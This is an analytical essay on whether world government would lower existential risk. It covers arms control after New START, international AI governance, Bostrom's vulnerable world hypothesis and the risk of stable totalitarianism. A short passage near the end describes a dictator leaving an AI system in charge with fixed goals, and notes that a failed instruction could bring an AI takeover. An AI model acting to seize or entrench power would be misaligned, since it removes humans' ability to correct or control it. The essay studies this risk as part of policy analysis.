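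Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones. A military stockpile of nerve agent takes up a lot of space, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample using the same equipment it needs for vaccines. Better inspection would probably not have made the biological treaty as reliable as the chemical one.

Political disputes can prevent inspection even when the technology exists. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has a global network of monitoring stations, but it is not in force because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Both were far smaller than the explosions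 the network can reliably identify. On-site inspectors might settle the question, but the treaty does not allow inspections until it is in force.

### The end of US–Russian limits

The nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow come closest to Deudney's idea of rivals binding each other. No authority stood above the two governments, and each checked the other's compliance. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of these treaties with the cuts in nuclear arsenals since the Cold War. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today.

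Deudney notes that the main treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. They reduced the number of weapons ready to launch quickly but didn't make the remaining ones slower to launch. He also credits one-world ideas with influencing Gorbachev and describes Ronald Reagan as strongly anti-nuclear. If he is right, the biggest cuts depended on two unusual leaders, which is worrying for any plan that needs decades of steady cooperation.

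The last of the treaties, New START, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Three years before it ended, Russia tried to use it as leverage to discourage American aid to Ukraine, according to Drozdenko (2026) in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries now have no binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades, and the UN has warned that the risk of nuclear use is the highest in decades, according to Sobhan (2026) in *New START*.

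Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions for a while, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A week after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. This restraint is voluntary. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

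The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) observed that they agreed on little except that none of the three leaders should be accountable to anyone.

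National identity, as well as security competition, may be an obstacle to binding limits. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear weapons are part of how nuclear-armed states see themselves, so their governments may keep them even when doing so makes their countries less safe. Better monitoring would not remove that motive.

### International measures on AI

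Deudney's approach suits AI less well than it suits nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced computer chip. Few companies can make the best chips, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. States could agree to license the biggest training runs and inspect the data centres. They could also apply Baruch's rule, so that an unlicensed run would be a violation whatever its purpose. But a finished AI system is a set of files that a thief can copy, and as methods improve, developers need fewer chips to get the same result. Deudney concedes that new technology constantly threatens to make arms control agreements obsolete, and agreements on AI would become obsolete much faster.

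His proposal for open laboratories would help rivals discover a dangerous project, but it might also teach others how to repeat it. That risk grows as such projects become easier to copy.

Governments have so far agreed mostly to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

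An unwritten understanding can still be useful. Each leader now has some reason to think that the other worries about the same danger, and an incident channel could stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the two governments may remember the agreement differently. One might take "human involvement" to mean that an officer approves each strike, and the other only that an officer switched the system on. Without a written text, neither could easily show that the other had broken the agreement.

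On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is still only a proposal. The independent checks would be the most important part to settle, because a promise to disclose incidents is worth little if nobody can find the ones a company or government hides.

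In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence without telling governments what to do, and the dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss it. Neither covers military uses of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) has also taken up the subject, with an October 2026 event, *Extreme risks from AI*, on the role of parliaments in setting limits. Parliamentarians can pass laws at home, but the IPU cannot require them to.

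None of these measures binds any government to limit what it builds. Some regional rules are binding. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and the Council of Europe has written an AI treaty that binds the states that ratify it. But the EU law exempts military systems and the treaty leaves out national defence, so neither would stop a military race between great powers.

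### The federalist reply

Federalists would say that nobody can rely on a system that its members may leave. The risk that at least one will leave grows with the number of members. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 1 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would leave within ten years would be about 60 per cent. Its departure might lead others to leave.

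Deudney can answer that a state that left would not have a usable weapon straight away. It would have to rebuild, either in view of monitors or after conspicuously expelling them, and other states could use that time to respond. A right to leave might also persuade governments to join, since few would enter an arrangement they could never leave. This is a good reply if other states do respond, but they did not respond effectively to North Korea.

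A federation that forbade its members to leave would not automatically do better. If a state with a large army left anyway, the federal government would have to fight it or let it go. Whether anyone can stop a state from leaving matters more than whether it has a legal right to leave. Only the federal plans that abolish national armies address this problem, and states have the most reason to refuse those plans.

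Craig criticizes Deudney on similar grounds. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so a body responsible for finding every one would need strong powers to search and to use force, and would begin to resemble the world state Deudney wants to avoid. Craig also expects that the United States would end up running this body, because no other liberal state is strong enough, and that China and Russia would therefore stay out. That objection relies partly on an earlier article in which Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry called for American-led promotion of democracy. It is weaker against a system of identical sites that every member monitors, which would not need an American commander. The first objection is harder to answer, because fortified sites that could rebuild weapons would make a few hidden warheads less decisive only if all the major powers trusted the sites enough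 to give up their current weapons.

Deudney thinks countries without nuclear weapons could begin the education, oaths and ceremonies among themselves and then press the nuclear states to join. That would be easy to start, but it would have the same weakness as an advisory assembly, because it would rely on persuading the nuclear states, where the danger is greatest.

### The case for elected oversight

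Supporters of a UN parliamentary assembly can accept specialised agencies and still ask who would oversee them. Baruch's Authority would have decided which research was too dangerous for anyone else to do, and could have revised those decisions as the science changed. An AI agency with similar powers could decide which companies may train advanced systems and which countries may have them. These decisions are political as well as technical. A board of government representatives, like the one that supervises the IAEA, might be too friendly to the strongest governments or to the industry it regulates.

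This reply gets some support from Deudney's own argument that nuclear weapons have made states more secretive and less accountable to their citizens. If secrecy is part of the problem, it would be strange to entrust the solution to another body that the public cannot question. Elected members could, for instance, ask an agency why it had inspected one country and not another.

But such oversight would improve the agency's fairness more than its speed. An assembly could not find a hidden laboratory, and a long public argument about how to respond might make *r* longer. Inspectors also hold information they cannot safely publish, such as the design of an enrichment plant or the weak points of an AI developer's security. Many national parliaments handle similar problems with small committees that meet in private and have access to secret documents. An international committee would need governments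 to trust foreign politicians with their secrets, and governments could refuse for the same reasons they refuse inspectors.

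## Would political unification lower existential risk?

Federalists and Deudney disagree about what should replace the present system, but both believe that competition between sovereign states causes much of the existential risk humanity faces. Jebari and Adler argue this most fully. They claim that a "world system of governance" would reduce most of the extinction risks researchers have identified, from nuclear war to asteroids.

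Jebari and Adler use this term for global institutions that would make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority their members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state with a monopoly of force would qualify. So would Deudney's arrangement, or a voluntary union with ties so close that war among its members was practically impossible, as in the EU. They think all of these would have similar effects on extinction risk.

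Part of their conclusion, that a world system of governance prevents war, is true by definition, because an institution that failed to make war less likely would not count as one. It is still an open question whether any institution people could actually build would have these effects, and the candidates differ greatly. EU members keep their own armies, France keeps its nuclear weapons, and the United Kingdom was free to leave in 2020. A world state could disarm its members and stop them from leaving, which would make it a stronger guarantee against war but also more dangerous if it went wrong.

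### The argument threat by threat

Jebari and Adler expect unification to reduce existential risk partly by making wars between great powers less likely. Only those powers have enough nuclear weapons to threaten human survival. Large wars can also spread disease, as the First World War helped to spread the influenza pandemic of 1918–20.

Unification would also reduce security competition. Great powers can endanger the world without fighting each other, by arming rebels, supporting coups, cutting off each other's access to technology and rushing dangerous weapons into service. Jebari and Adler also apply this to AI, since a government that fears losing a race has less reason to wait for safety tests.

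Finally, unification would make cooperation easier. A common authority could tax or penalise countries that free-ride and compensate those that invest in safety. Governments could also spend less on their armed forces, which cost the world about $2.4 trillion in 2023, although Jebari and Adler admit that governments might not spend the savings on reducing risk.

The table's middle column follows Jebari and Adler, and the last column lists dangers that would probably remain even if unification worked as intended.

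| Threat | How unification might reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No great-power war or arms race | Civil wars, coups and accidents, if anyone still had the weapons |
| Engineered pathogens | No rival weapons programmes; common rules for laboratories | Terrorism, and accidents in lawful research |
| AI | No race between governments; common safety rules | Competition between companies, and developers who wrongly believe a system is safe |
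| Climate change | Penalties for free-riders; payments to countries that invest in cutting emissions | Voters and industries that resist the cost |
| Natural pandemics | Shared data and vaccines; fewer wars to spread disease | New diseases, and travel that spreads them |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Enough trust to build joint defences; a coordinated response | Eruptions, which nobody can prevent |

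The argument that unification would lower existential risk is strongest for nuclear war. Two countries that no longer feared each other would have little reason to keep thousands of warheads ready. But in some well-known estimates, nuclear war makes up a small part of the total risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He guesses that if the great powers were certain not to fight one another, the total would fall by about a tenth. On these figures, most of the benefit of unification would have to come from slower and better-regulated work on AI and biotechnology.

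Jebari and Adler assume that a world authority would use its power to stop free-riding on climate change. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of world government, points out that national governments can already charge polluters within their borders, yet most spend billions subsidising cars and fossil fuels. Free-riding explains why a country might do too little to cut emissions, but not why it would pay to increase them. The likelier reason is that the industries and voters who receive the subsidies have political influence, which they would also have under a world government.

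Jebari and Adler have better evidence from the coronavirus pandemic. Countries hoarded protective equipment and tests, withheld important data, and in some cases spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. A world health authority might have prevented much of this. Jebari and Adler also criticise counterproductive border closures, but separate states had an advantage here. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and had very few deaths before vaccines arrived, and a single world policy might not have allowed it to close them.

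Trust can matter as much as money in defending Earth against asteroids. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. He thought such a system would increase the risk of extinction unless there were global institutions to build trust.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Jebari and Adler focus mainly on what states do to one another, but some future technologies might let individuals cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. The urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

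Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

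Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so a world can be vulnerable in his sense without facing an existential risk. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

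Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different powers:

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Powers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every state, and a world authority to compel states that refuse |
| Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | A world authority over states |
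| Very many people each do a little harm | Global warming several times as severe as expected | A world authority that makes every state regulate, usually without close surveillance |
| A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Neither power would reliably help; more caution and research might |

To show what extremely effective policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI software would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. The system would cost $140 a year per person, less than 1 per cent of world output. He argues that governments might have to build it before anyone discovers the dangerous technology, because construction would take years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. But he describes how a despotic government could misuse the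 system, and he doesn't conclude whether, overall, the world should build one.

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado with libertarian views, reached a similar conclusion reluctantly. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, argues roughly as follows:

1. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects at lower cost.
2. Almost any technology that can do great good can also do great harm.
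3. If both trends continue, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
4. Among billions of people, at least one will want to.

The last step requires only a tiny proportion of people to be dangerous. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of using such a weapon in a given year, the chance of nobody using one that year would be about 0.03 per cent.

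Huemer considers restricting only the most dangerous technologies, but doubts that governments could identify them all in advance. He also considers better defences, but thinks destruction is usually easier than protection. The option he is left with is constant monitoring of everyone, including government officials, and he invites readers to suggest something better. When some readers objected that governments are dangerous too, he replied that a large group is much less likely than some lone individual to decide to destroy humanity.

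Huemer does not mention a world government in his solution, which would need one only if some states refused to monitor their citizens. Bostrom extends the argument to world government, saying that if one malicious act could kill billions, even a single state without adequate safeguards would be unacceptable.

Neither argument gives much support to the limited federation that most federalists want. A world government that controlled nuclear weapons and inspected dangerous laboratories could deal with Bostrom's first-strike example. It could not stop people from making a weapon at home unless it watched them or made national governments do so. Federalists who base their case on this danger therefore need to defend much greater powers than they usually propose.

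*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests that new technology can protect people as well as endanger them. Better vaccines, protective equipment or immune systems, for example, might defeat an engineered virus without mass surveillance. The essay therefore favours rapid progress on many fronts, so that protective inventions arrive sooner. One reader commented that an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. This objection is convincing for fast-spreading pathogens, because even an existing vaccine takes time to make and distribute. But the essay gives a good reason for a world regulator to avoid broad bans, which could delay defences as well as weapons.

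### How much safer, how soon and for how long

Many researchers who study extinction risk believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils". According to this hypothesis, the risk is much higher now than in the past and will remain high for a few centuries, but will then fall permanently to a very low level. Supporters have often said little about why it would fall. Jebari and Adler propose political unification as the cause.

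Ord estimates the existential risk for this century at one in six, counting an irreversible collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) cites a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median estimate for extinction alone by 2100 was 19 per cent. Both numbers are informed guesses, so calculations based on them can show only how the risk would accumulate if the guesses were right.

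If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent.

Suppose that unification comes after two centuries and halves the risk, to 1 in 12 per century. The chance of surviving until unification is (5/6)^2, or about 69 per cent. The chance of surviving the next eight centuries is (11/12)^8, or about 50 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 35 per cent chance of surviving the whole thousand years, and so a 65 per cent chance of catastrophe. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

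| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| The risk stays at 1 in 6 per century | 84% |
| Unification after two centuries halves the risk | 65% |
| Unification after two centuries cuts the risk to 1 in 1,000 per century | 31% |
| Unification after five centuries cuts the risk to 1 in 1,000 per century | 60% |
| Unification after two centuries cuts the risk to 1 in 1,000 per century, but collapses three centuries later | 72% |

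Nearly all of the 31 per cent comes from the two centuries before unification, so even an almost perfect world government would arrive too late to prevent most of that risk. Durability also matters, because an almost perfect government that collapsed after three centuries would leave a higher total risk than one that lasted but only halved the risk.

Halving the risk would not end the time of perils. Humanity would survive for about six centuries on average at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, twelve at 1 in 12, and 1,000 at 1 in 1,000. Jebari and Adler do not estimate how far unification would lower the risk. They argue only that it would probably make the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, survivable, and would give humanity time to find other ways to reduce the risk.

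They also have little evidence that a world system of governance would last. They cite theorists who expect one to be stable, including Wendt and Deudney, but nobody has ever governed the whole world. New dangers might also appear after unification. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* includes a scenario in which humanity survives one time of perils with the help of AI and then faces another great danger.

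### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad doubts that unification would reduce the risk nearly enough, and Jebari and Adler try to answer him. He assumes that a national government has an incentive to protect its own citizens, whereas a world government would have an incentive to protect everyone. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a world government's incentive to prevent extinction would be only about twenty times as strong as the American government's. It would be only about six times as strong as that of China's government, since China has about 17 per cent. Thorstad thinks this difference is much too small to reassure anyone who believes that the risk is very high now.

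Jebari and Adler reply that unification would help by changing the structure of the international system. States would have less reason to fight or race each other, even if their governments cared no more about extinction than they do now.

The two-state race supports their reply. Each state raced because it gained 1 by doing so, whatever its rival did. A government that cared equally about both countries would choose restraint, because their combined total is 6 if both hold back, 5 if one races and 4 if both race. If the countries had equal populations, this government would represent only twice as many people as each national government did, yet it would make the opposite choice. Risk can therefore fall by much more than a government's concern increases.

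The reply is weaker for expensive safety measures. In the earlier free-rider example, a measure brought a benefit of 2 to each of ten states. One state acting alone would pay no more than 2 for it, and a world government would pay up to 20. But a world government would refuse to pay 30, even if the measure also protected people born centuries later, because those people cannot vote. Unification might therefore do a great deal to stop arms races but still leave work that mainly benefits future generations underfunded.

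Thorstad's calculation may even be too favourable to a world government, because it assumes that governments serve the people they represent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that well-organised groups would find a world government easier to exploit than a national one. The burden of a subsidy or a dangerous exemption would be spread over billions more people, so each would have less reason to resist it. This is plausible for matters most voters ignore, such as safety rules for a particular kind of laboratory, but less so for a nuclear arms race, which many people would notice and oppose.

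### Civil war

Political unification would not prevent war just by abolishing the borders between states. Civil wars can be as destructive as international ones, and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed perhaps 20 million people or more. A nuclear war between two regions of a world state would affect the climate about as much as the same war between separate countries.

A world state that kept a nuclear arsenal would also face the risk of a coup. The August 1991 coup against Gorbachev failed within days, but according to Bostrom, its leaders at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, the devices for authorising a launch.

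Jebari and Adler's argument about great-power war therefore depends heavily on what happens to the weapons. If the regions had no armies and nobody had nuclear weapons, a civil war would be much less likely to threaten humanity's survival. A world state that left large forces under regional control might be little safer than the present system. The members of a loose union would keep their forces, so peace would depend on continued trust.

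*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and claims that a global surveillance state would seek out dangerous weapons and AI to stay in power. This is a real concern if the government faced widespread resistance. But without foreign rivals, it would be under less pressure to deploy such weapons and AI before testing them properly, so it might be less reckless than today's great powers, though more oppressive.

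### One decision-maker and shared mistakes

Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, there would be no independent country left to show that another policy worked better. (The worst case would be a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.)

Having many decision-makers can be dangerous too. Suppose ten governments could each carry out a scheme to cool the climate that would be disastrous, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 65 per cent. A single authority with the same judgement would have a 10 per cent chance of going ahead. Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

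Unification is a disadvantage when any one government could prevent a disaster by itself. Suppose ten governments could each deflect an approaching asteroid, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to act. All ten would almost never fail together, whereas an equally reliable world government would still have a 10 per cent chance of failing. Unification is therefore more useful against disasters that a single reckless actor could cause than against threats like the asteroid.

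Some mistakes would be just as likely in a united world. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists working for a world government could have made the same error.

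Rivalry can still make such errors more dangerous. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They could have waited in a united world, but in the middle of a war they might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Unification can give scientists more time to check their work, though it cannot guarantee good science.

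### Dangers during the transition

Creating a world government might be very dangerous, even if the government might be safe once established. Governments that expected to lose their independence might attack while they still could. A superpower might also try to unite the world by force and start the great-power war that unification was supposed to prevent. In 1947 the American political theorist James Burnham predicted that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that monopolised them.

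The further ahead people look, the more risk they could justify taking in the transition. Suppose unification would cut existential risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12 per century, but the attempt to unite carried a one-off risk of catastrophe. Over the following century, humanity would be safer overall only if that one-off risk were below about 9 per cent. Over eight centuries, the limit would rise to about 53 per cent, because the benefit would accumulate for longer.

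This arithmetic compares unification only with doing nothing, so it does not by itself justify an extremely reckless attempt to unite the world. If treaties could also halve the risk without a war of conquest, there would be no reason to accept the extra danger. The calculation also assumes that unification would succeed and last. A gradual, voluntary union would probably be much safer to create than an empire, but it might take longer, and the ordinary risk would continue in the meantime.

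### What an advisory assembly could contribute

A UN parliamentary assembly with only advisory powers could do little to prevent a war between great powers, because it could not disarm them or make them accept a settlement. But it might sometimes change how governments judged the consequences of a war. For example, Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter. An assembly could take evidence on such a risk from climate scientists and ask governments to respond.

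Hearings could help reduce security competition in a similar way. If the evidence convinced rival governments that racing endangered them as much as anyone else, each might hold back as long as it expected the other to do so. This could not work if racing did give one side a lasting advantage.

The assembly could contribute more to cooperation. In a pandemic, it could compare countries' vaccine supplies, question health officials who were willing to attend, and propose a way to share costs. It could not tax a country that hoarded vaccines or compensate one that gave them away.

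A UN parliamentary assembly might be most useful against shared mistakes, since finding an error in a calculation doesn't require military force. The assembly could ask independent scientists to review a risky experiment or technology before anyone went ahead. This would add a check while leaving national governments and their existing checks in place. But much of the most dangerous research is secret, and governments would decide what the scientists could see.

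If the assembly reduced existential risk by 1 per cent of its present level, Ord's estimate for the century would fall from about 16.7 to 16.5 per cent. Even this small reduction would be worth far more than the assembly would cost. Over a thousand years, however, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 83.8 to 83.5 per cent.

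## Could a world government become a permanent tyranny?

A world government might prevent nuclear war and still leave humanity worse off if it became a tyranny that nobody could remove. Totalitarian governments demand complete obedience and enforce it with surveillance, mass violence and an official ideology. So far none has lasted much longer than a human lifetime. Stable totalitarianism would be such a regime that lasted for a very long time, perhaps forever, because nothing inside or outside it could bring it down.

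### Caplan's argument

In *The totalitarian threat*, the American economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that a world government would make permanent tyranny more likely. Totalitarian states have often softened when a dictator died and the next leader believed in the system less. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Hitler's Germany never reached a succession, because foreign armies destroyed it after twelve years.

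Caplan thinks successors lose faith largely because they can compare their country with freer ones. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but then it would fall behind its rivals. If it let them learn from those rivals, some would discover how much better people live elsewhere. He calls this "the totalitarian dilemma" in extracts from the chapter that he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005). A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind.

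Technology might also make changes of leader less risky for a regime. In a passage he later quoted on Econlib, Caplan imagines a government using genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the ruling party, or eventually breeding citizens for loyalty.

Caplan thinks fear could lead people to create such a government. An early version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, describes his view that fascism and communism persuaded people of a grave danger and then demanded great sacrifices to meet it. In another extract, on Econlib (2008), he warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for world government, and that unification might be the greater threat.

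History partly supports this argument. Myron Rush argues in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, an article from the early 1960s, that any personal dictatorship is certain to face a succession crisis. He adds that the crisis can end in a new settlement or in collapse, and that some regimes have several dictators in turn. A succession therefore gives people only a chance to escape tyranny.

North Korea is a difficult case for Caplan. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, although South Korea is far richer and freer. North Korea has fallen far behind, as the dilemma predicts, but the regime has survived.

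Caplan also suggested, in a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* on Econlib, that totalitarian leaders forbid contact between ordinary citizens and foreigners more out of paranoia than because it would seriously endanger them. His argument depends on what future leaders know, and there have been too few totalitarian successions to test it properly.

A reader of Econlib offered a different explanation for milder successors. A ruthless dictator gets rid of anyone ruthless enough to be a threat, so the people left to take over are less brutal. If this is right, a totalitarian world government might soften too, even with no freer countries to compare it with.

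### His estimates

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours quotes his figures:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
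| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These are the judgements of one economist, Caplan, who calls the answer guesswork, and there are no past world governments to check it against. He also wrote in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

The 25 per cent figure includes cases in which only one country is left because a totalitarian state has conquered all the others, and these cases push it up. A federation negotiated by democracies might be much safer. The 250-fold difference between the last two figures therefore does not mean that a treaty creating a federation would make permanent tyranny 250 times as likely.

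It is also unclear which federations would count as a single country. Clark and Sohn's plan comes much closer to being one than Bummel's, because it would abolish national armies.

### How a regime might gain and keep world power

Stephen Clare's (2024) fuller version of the 80,000 Hours guide divides the path to stable totalitarianism into three steps. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate the world or a large part of it, and then entrench itself.

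According to the guide, totalitarian regimes will probably keep emerging, since about half of the world's countries are autocracies. It would be harder for one to dominate the world. The British Empire at its peak had only about a quarter of the world's land and people, and communist governments ruled only about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s. A state with much better AI than its rivals might go further by conquering other countries or threatening them until they gave in. A totalitarian movement could also take over a world government that others had built for good reasons, just as the Nazis gained a powerful state by taking over Germany.

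To entrench itself, the regime would have to deal with foreign rivals, resistance at home and the death of its leader. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could help with all of these:

- Advanced weapons and constant monitoring could stop any rival from building up its strength.
- Surveillance and better lie detection could expose a conspiracy while it was still small. Autonomous weapons would also free a dictator from depending on soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders.
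- A dictator could leave an AI system in charge, with instructions to pursue the same goals for ever. Backup copies and error-correcting software would help to keep those goals from changing.

A dictator who relied on a very capable AI system for succession would need a reliable way to control it, and nobody has one yet. If the instructions went wrong, the result might be an AI takeover instead of the regime the dictator wanted. Technology can also help the dictator's opponents, for instance by letting them send encrypted messages.

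Some people doubt that any regime could be permanent. One participant in an online discussion, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, thought most historians and political scientists would find the idea far-fetched. Even a ruling family with no enemies would probably change its beliefs over thousands of years. An AI system that never changed would remove this protection, so the argument that a tyranny could be permanent seems to depend heavily on AI.

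80,000 Hours roughly estimates that, over about the next century, there is a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives about 0.3 per cent.

Caplan's 5 per cent covers a thousand years, which is about 0.5 per cent per century if spread evenly, so the two estimates are fairly close. The remaining difference reflects the guide's view that the path has several unlikely steps and that other countries would fight hard to stop a would-be world dictator. The earlier version also said that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would eventually end.

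The 0.3 per cent estimate is of limited use for judging a world government because it reflects expected resistance from other countries, and there would be none once the world had united. If their absence raised the chance of success in the last step from 5 to 50 per cent, the total would rise to about 3 per cent.

### Could a protective government become the danger?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a world government would probably raise existential risk overall. The essay mainly responds to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance, and it compares a powerful world government to a powerful AI system with the wrong goals.

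A world government charged with preventing every possible catastrophe would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to silence its opponents and find scapegoats for its failures. It might also block harmless inventions, because new industries create new groups with money and influence. This could happen even if its leaders sincerely wanted to protect humanity. Leaders who cared only about their own religion or class could use the same powers while everyone else bore the risks.

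The essay points out that in many of the deadliest events in history, governments killed or starved people inside their own borders. It also treats enforced stagnation as an existential risk, because a world that stopped developing might eventually be destroyed by a natural disaster it had never learned to survive.

This is a strong argument against a government that watches everybody, but a weaker one against a federation that inspects a few kinds of laboratory and weapons site. According to the essay itself, some global governance can have big advantages. The essay also gives no estimate of how much risk a world government would remove, so it does not show that total risk would rise.

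One critic replied that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only during a limited period of high danger. The author answered that temporary surveillance powers work only if there is a reliable way to take them back. That is hard to dispute, because the officials using the powers would be the ones who had to give them up.

### Safeguards that nobody outside could restore

Federalists would rely on divided powers, courts, a limited list of subjects and, in some plans, armed forces kept in several hands.

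Herb Kahler, defending world government in the comments on Caplan's Econlib post, added that it would have no foreign enemy. Despots often use foreign enemies to justify extraordinary powers. But governments can also find enemies at home, as Stalin did in the purges, and a government created to prevent catastrophes could accuse any opponent of planning one. Another commenter replied that governments already ignore constitutional limits, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave.

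When safeguards fail in one country, outsiders can sometimes restore them. Hitler took office in 1933 under a constitution with an elected parliament, courts and state governments. Within about a year none of them could restrain him, and foreign armies had to defeat Germany before its western half regained constitutional government.

India recovered from authoritarian rule without foreign armies. Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and censored the press under emergency rule from 1975, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment. Gandhi called an election in 1977, lost it and left office. This shows that a large federation can restore democracy from within, but Gandhi chose to hold the election, and a more ruthless leader might not have.

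A world federation would always have to repair itself:

| Safeguard | How it could fail | Who inside the federation could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided powers | One party controls every institution, or an emergency law lets the executive rule alone | Voters, if elections are still free |
| Courts | The government ignores rulings or appoints loyal judges | Officials and soldiers who obey the courts anyway |
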